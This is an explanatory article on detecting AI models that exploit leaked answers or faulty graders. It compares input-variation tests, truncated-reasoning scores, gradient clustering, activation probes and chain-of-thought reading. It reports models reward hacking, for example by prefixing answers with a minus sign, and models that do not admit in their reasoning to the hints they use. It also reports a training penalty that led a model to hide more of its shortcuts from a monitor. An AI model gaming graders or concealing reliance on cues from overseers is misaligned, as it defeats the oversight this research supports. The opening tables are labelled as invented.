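Suppose a model reads a short program and states the number the program prints, but a metadata field called "expected output" accidentally contains that number. The overseer runs the same 200 programs with four versions of the field: the right number, a wrong but plausible number (such as one more than the right answer), nothing, and the right number for a different program, from shuffling the values.

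The table gives invented results for six models. Each cell shows the share of correct answers and, in brackets, the share of answers that copy a false field.

| What the model does | Field right | Field wrong | Field blank | Field shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the field | 70% | 70% (0%) | 70% | 70% (0%) |
| Copies the field and can hardly solve the task | 100% | 0% (100%) | 5% | 0% (100%) |
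| Copies the field but can usually solve the task | 100% | 0% (100%) | 70% | 0% (100%) |
| Copies the field if the value is plausible | 100% | 0% (100%) | 70% | 70% (0%) |
| Uses the field only when it cannot solve the task | 100% | 70% (30%) | 70% | 70% (30%) |
| Ignores the value but does worse when the field looks unusual | 70% | 55% (0%) | 55% | 55% (0%) |

No single column distinguishes all six models. An overseer who only blanked the field would see the same 70% for four of them. One who only shuffled it would miss the model that copies plausible values, because that model does not copy a number that could not have come from the program. In the last row, accuracy falls by 15 points even though the model never copies the field, so the overseer has to record which wrong answers a model gives as well as how many.

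The model that uses the field only when it can't work out the answer gets a perfect score when the field is right, which overstates its ability by 30 points. This reliance may look harmless because a wrong field doesn't change any answer the model would have gotten right.

Real models will mix these patterns. Suppose a model follows the field on a random share $r$ of the programs and solves the rest with accuracy $a$. Then

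$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{field right}) = r + (1-r)a, \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid \text{field wrong}) = (1-r)a,$$

and the difference between them is $r$, whatever the model's ability. With $r = 0.4$ and $a = 0.7$, the scores are 82% and 42%, and the score with a blank field is 70%.

A model can also reach the planted number through its own mistake, especially if the number is only one off. To correct for this, the overseer can subtract how often the model gives the same number when the field is blank:

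$$P(\text{answer} = v \mid \text{field} = v) - P(\text{answer} = v \mid \text{field blank}).$$

If the model gives the planted number 46% of the time with the false field and 6% of the time without it, the field accounts for 40 percentage points. Using the same programs in all four versions keeps differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison. If each version used a different set of 200 programs, chance alone could produce gaps of almost 10 points.

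### Shortcuts that nobody listed

The four-cell test cannot detect reliance on a channel that the overseer did not think to vary. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case from SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, in which coding agents found the solution in later changes in the project's history. An overseer who had varied only the bug report and the tests would have missed this.

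Overseers can also miss a model's reliance on one leak when a second leak carries the same information. If the expected number appears in both a test file and the metadata, a model that loses one can read the other, so blanking only one seems to have no effect.

Sometimes the shortcut is a flaw in how answers are scored rather than something in the input. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model that gets a high score without doing the intended task is reward hacking. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with a faulty grader that accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The models learned to work through a problem normally and put a minus sign in front of the result, which no change to the problem's text would have exposed.

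### How early the answer is available

TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) is a method for detecting shortcuts that does not require the overseer to know what the shortcut is. It assumes that using a shortcut takes less work than doing the task. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that needs this reasoning should not be able to answer well until most of it is done, while a model with a shortcut may be able to answer well almost at once.

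TRACE cuts the written reasoning at several points, such as after 10%, 20% and 30%, and forces the model to answer immediately. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and calculated the share that the grader accepted. For code, they took one answer and usually calculated the share of tests it passed. If $R(x)$ is the average reward after a fraction $x$ of the reasoning, the TRACE score is the area under the curve:

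$$A = \int_0^1 R(x)\,dx.$$

Suppose the reward rises in a straight line to 0.9 over the first tenth of the reasoning and stays there. The area is a small triangle plus a long rectangle:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)(0.9) + (0.9)(0.9) = 0.855,$$

or about 0.86. If the reward instead rises steadily and reaches 0.9 only at the end, the area is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1)(0.9) = 0.45$. Both models earn the same final reward, and their written reasoning may be equally long and equally convincing.

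The overseer still has to decide what counts as a high score. Wang, Joshi and colleagues set the threshold at the model's average score before reinforcement learning, because they assumed the model had not yet learned to hack.

The researchers tested TRACE on small models they had trained to exploit known loopholes. In one math setting, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. To label the hacks, the researchers replaced this hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed, which is the "field wrong" cell of the four-cell test. They compared TRACE with monitors, which were larger language models that read the reasoning and judged whether it showed cheating. They scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

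For a model with 3 billion parameters trained on the disguised hint, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On code, where the prompt openly contained the solution and an instruction not to cheat, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. Larger monitors did better, but scores improved little between 14 billion and 72 billion parameters.

The written reasoning sometimes contained a clue. On a problem about arranging books on a shelf, one model wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 equals 48, which was the number in the hint, but the product is 96. The 72-billion-parameter monitor mostly relied on errors of this kind. It had much less to notice when models used the minus-sign trick, because the reasoning before the final answer was ordinary. TRACE detected the trick because the models already gave negative answers when forced to answer early.

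The researchers also disguised the hint as a calculation, for example writing 12 as 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn these hints but eventually earned nearly full reward. The monitor caught the harder hints more easily because the models had to write out the calculation. Reading the reasoning therefore seems to work worst on the shortcuts that take the least computation, which TRACE should detect most easily.

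TRACE can also help an overseer identify the shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues put the ID hint into about a quarter of the training problems, sorted the responses into two groups by TRACE score, and asked a language model how the groups differed. It identified the ID numbers, but failed to do so when the responses were grouped by the monitor's verdicts instead. This loophole was simple and planted, and they expect real ones to be harder to extract. But once an overseer suspects a particular shortcut, the four-cell test can confirm it.

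### When an early answer is innocent

A high TRACE score shows that the answer was available early, which can happen without cheating. The problem may be easy, or the model may remember the answer from training. In multiple-choice questions and some logic puzzles, the models relied less on their written reasoning, perhaps because they could guess among the options. Some models also "overthink", writing several more paragraphs after they have settled on the right answer, which raises the score. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest comparing the trained model with the original on clean problems to estimate how much overthinking has raised the scores.

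The method can also miss hacks. If the original model already used hints in the prompt, the threshold is too high. One model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to exploit a faulty code grader without writing any reasoning, so the method had no reasoning to cut.

Forcing an early answer can also change which source a model uses, since a model that would have solved the problem without the hint may use it when it has no chance to think. Removal experiments have the same problem, but it does not seem to have mattered much in the mathematics experiments, because models trained without loopholes still scored low on the same hinted problems. A model would be more likely to use a hint that openly states the answer.

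### Successors that need no grader, or use gradients

TRACE needs a grader, which many real tasks lack. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the grader's verdict with the model's final answer. They cut the reasoning off at 30-token intervals, made the model answer five times at each cutoff, and recorded how early at least four of the five answers matched its final answer.

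A test of this method used 50 school mathematics problems and a compressed 3-billion-parameter model. The model answered each problem twice, once normally and once with the line "Hint: the answer is" followed by the correct number. It typically settled on its final answer after 73% of its reasoning without the hint, and after 3% with it. The measure separated the two kinds of response with an AUC of 0.88. The AUC rose to 0.93 among the 40 problems that the model solved both ways, so the method was not just detecting wrong answers.

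The experiment shows more about whether a hint was available than about whether the model used it. The hint stayed in the prompt during the forced answers, so the model could copy it after a few words regardless of how it had solved the problem. Without a hint, the model also solved 40 of the 50 problems. Replacing the hints with wrong ones, as in the TRACE experiments, would have shown which responses depended on the hints. Shen and colleagues fairly describe the measure as a way to rank responses for closer inspection.

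*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes another successor, GRIFT, which uses the model's gradients instead of its text or forced answers. For each response, GRIFT computes the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that response would change the model's weights, and compresses it into a short list of numbers. It then sorts the responses into two groups by their gradients. An expert inspects the 16 most typical responses in each group and decides which group contains the hacks. In the experiments, strong language models served as the expert.

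| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a leaked solution | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Multiple-choice logic questions | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |

The F1 scores cover the part of training when hacking was spreading but not yet universal. In mathematics, GRIFT detected hacks from the earliest checkpoints, when the other methods reached at most 53%. Its detection got worse once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because the grouping method tends to produce groups of similar size.

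The result for logic questions is less certain than the one for code. The researchers had no hint to swap, so GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning in each response was sound, and GRIFT's score partly measures agreement with GPT-5. Two groups of gradients could also differ in something other than hacking, such as topic or layout, just as some probes for "testing" detected the format of an exam. Inspecting 32 responses reduces this risk, but only if the hacks leave signs the inspector can recognize.

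*HACKTRACE* (2026) instead uses a probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B, and subtracts the probe's hacking score from the reward during training. False alarms therefore penalize honest work. Early in training, in a setting with conflicting tests, 2.6% of honest solutions that passed received a hacking score of at least 0.5, compared with 0.2% under a rival probe. Simple rules about behavior also produce false alarms. One rule flagged programs that failed on hidden inputs and printed a constant, nothing, or an answer from the visible tests. Of the 119 responses it flagged, a judge confirmed only 82 as hacks. The others were honest programs that crashed, timed out or had a bug.

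### Whether models admit to using a hint

Reading a model's reasoning is the easiest of these methods, but its value depends on how often models mention the cues that influence them. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), experimenters added a hint to multiple-choice questions, selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

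Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, using only hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the answer given by a text hint, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor suggested", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

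| Hint | Cases | Admitted, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Admitted, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
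| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure, according to the stricter judge. The metadata tag closely resembles the "expected output" field. Models failed to acknowledge the tag in 30% of the cases where it changed their answer, so an overseer who relied on admissions would miss those cases.

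Some of these failures may be switches that the hint did not cause. Young also tested a hint with no text, which only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and found 186 switches. Suppose each text hint also came with about 186 switches that it had not caused, and none of them counted as an admission. The true rates would then be about 50% for the earlier conversation and 84% for the unauthorized answer, a smaller gap than the one measured.

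In some cases, the choice of judge made an even larger difference than the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), the phrase search and panel counted 97.3% of responses to the professor hint as admissions, while Claude counted 53.9% of the same responses. The two methods disagreed on 885 responses, and the phrase search and panel were more lenient on 883 of them. The phrase search accepts "the professor suggested B, but let me check" because it mentions the hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The choice of method also changed the rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B placing first of the 12 models by the lenient method and seventh by the strict one. Young did not have people label a sample of responses, so neither set of rates has an independent check.

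The better standard depends on what the overseer wants to know. A bare mention of a channel is enough reason to run a four-cell test on it, but it does not show that the channel determined the answer.

Overseers also need to see the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, though a short final answer also has less room to mention the hint.

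All of Young's hints were wrong, but a leaked answer is usually right. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds for other models, studies like Young's overestimate how often a model will report a leak that helps it.

### Influence without a mention

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it does not mention the hint. A written explanation leaves out much of what happened inside the model, and the hint may have shaped the argument without being named in it. For example, a model given a professor's opinion may generate reasons for it, and those reasons may then lead the model to agree.

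To test this, they separated two routes from hint to answer. Let $p(\text{question}, \text{reasoning})$ be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The researchers could combine a question with reasoning that the model had written for the other version of the question:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(\text{hint}, \text{original reasoning}) - p(\text{no hint}, \text{original reasoning}),$$

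$$\text{indirect effect} = p(\text{no hint}, \text{hinted reasoning}) - p(\text{no hint}, \text{original reasoning}).$$

Suppose the probability is 0.10 with the original reasoning and no hint. If adding only the hint raises it to 0.25, the direct effect is 0.15. If instead replacing only the reasoning with what the model wrote when given the hint raises it to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35, so the hint had more influence through the reasoning than directly.

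The professor's opinion had an indirect effect in three small models, even though their reasoning did not name the hint. For a metadata tag, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests the models took the answer from the tag and wrote reasoning to fit it. This fits the TRACE results, where the most obvious leaks left the least evidence in the text.

However, an indirect effect does not prove that the model used its reasoning to reach the answer. If a model takes the answer from the hint, invents an argument and ends with "so the answer is B", that text will also push a model without the hint towards B. Removing the stated conclusion before the swap would be a useful check.

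Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one named the professor reached almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B, though it stayed below 50% for the other two small models. For metadata tags, extra attempts hardly helped. The researchers take the rise as evidence that the reasoning is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But repeated attempts make any occasional event more likely. A model that names the hint 13% of the time, independently on each attempt, has an 89% chance of naming it at least once in 16:

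$$1 - 0.87^{16} = 0.89.$$

A nearly flat curve could likewise come from a very low rate. Their automatic judge also recognized admissions poorly, with 36% precision and 31% recall, though their other test results held on a subset with no words from the hint. Whatever the explanation, sampling more responses helps an overseer, because a single admission can reveal a channel that was not on the list.

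Both sides of this dispute mostly study hints that a model can use without writing anything down. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) distinguishes this implicit influence from explicit cases, such as coding agents that cheat over many steps. A monitor is more likely to catch the explicit cases, because a model usually needs to do some written planning to tamper with a test but can copy a number from a metadata field without any.

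### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training a model not to write about shortcuts can make them harder to detect from its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. By the end of the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%.

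Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a small run that was not part of any production model, in a passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

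If the 26% applies to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model's remarks about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned, though it comes from one pair of runs.

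Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same problem could affect the other detectors. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect, but did not test, that a model penalized for a high TRACE score would learn to use the shortcut only at the end of its reasoning. Using GRIFT to select which responses a model should learn from reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task. That is encouraging, but selecting examples once puts less pressure on a detector than penalizing its score throughout reinforcement learning.

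### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what a positive result proves.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell test | Control of the input, and the answers | Four runs per task, plus the work of listing channels | A particular channel changes the answers, by a measured amount |
| TRACE | The reasoning, a way to cut it and force an answer, a grader and a baseline | Dozens of short answers per response | The model could earn the reward before finishing its reasoning |
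| Self-commitment latency | As for TRACE, without the grader | Dozens of short answers per response | The model could already give its final answer early on |
| GRIFT | The model's weights | One gradient calculation per response, and 32 responses to inspect | The response resembles a group that contains apparent hacks |
| Probe on activations | The model's activations and labeled examples | Low once someone has trained the probe | The response resembles known hacks internally |
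| Reading the reasoning | The full reasoning | About half a cent per response with Young's judge | The model mentioned the cue or, by a strict judge, seemed to depend on it |

Only the four-cell test measures reliance directly, and it works only for channels on the list. The other methods are better for finding candidate channels. An overseer could read all the reasoning, since that takes little effort, and run TRACE on a sample. If high-scoring responses share a feature, such as an ID number, the four-cell test can show whether that feature changes the answers. Reading the actions without the reasoning also helps, because a model's explanation can mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5's did.

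If changing a field has no effect over many tasks, the model probably does not depend on that field for that kind of task. An overseer learns much less from finding that the reasoning never mentions the field, particularly if training has put pressure on the reasoning. Many commercial services show only a summary of the reasoning and give no access to weights or activations, so outside auditors may only be able to change the input and compare the answers.
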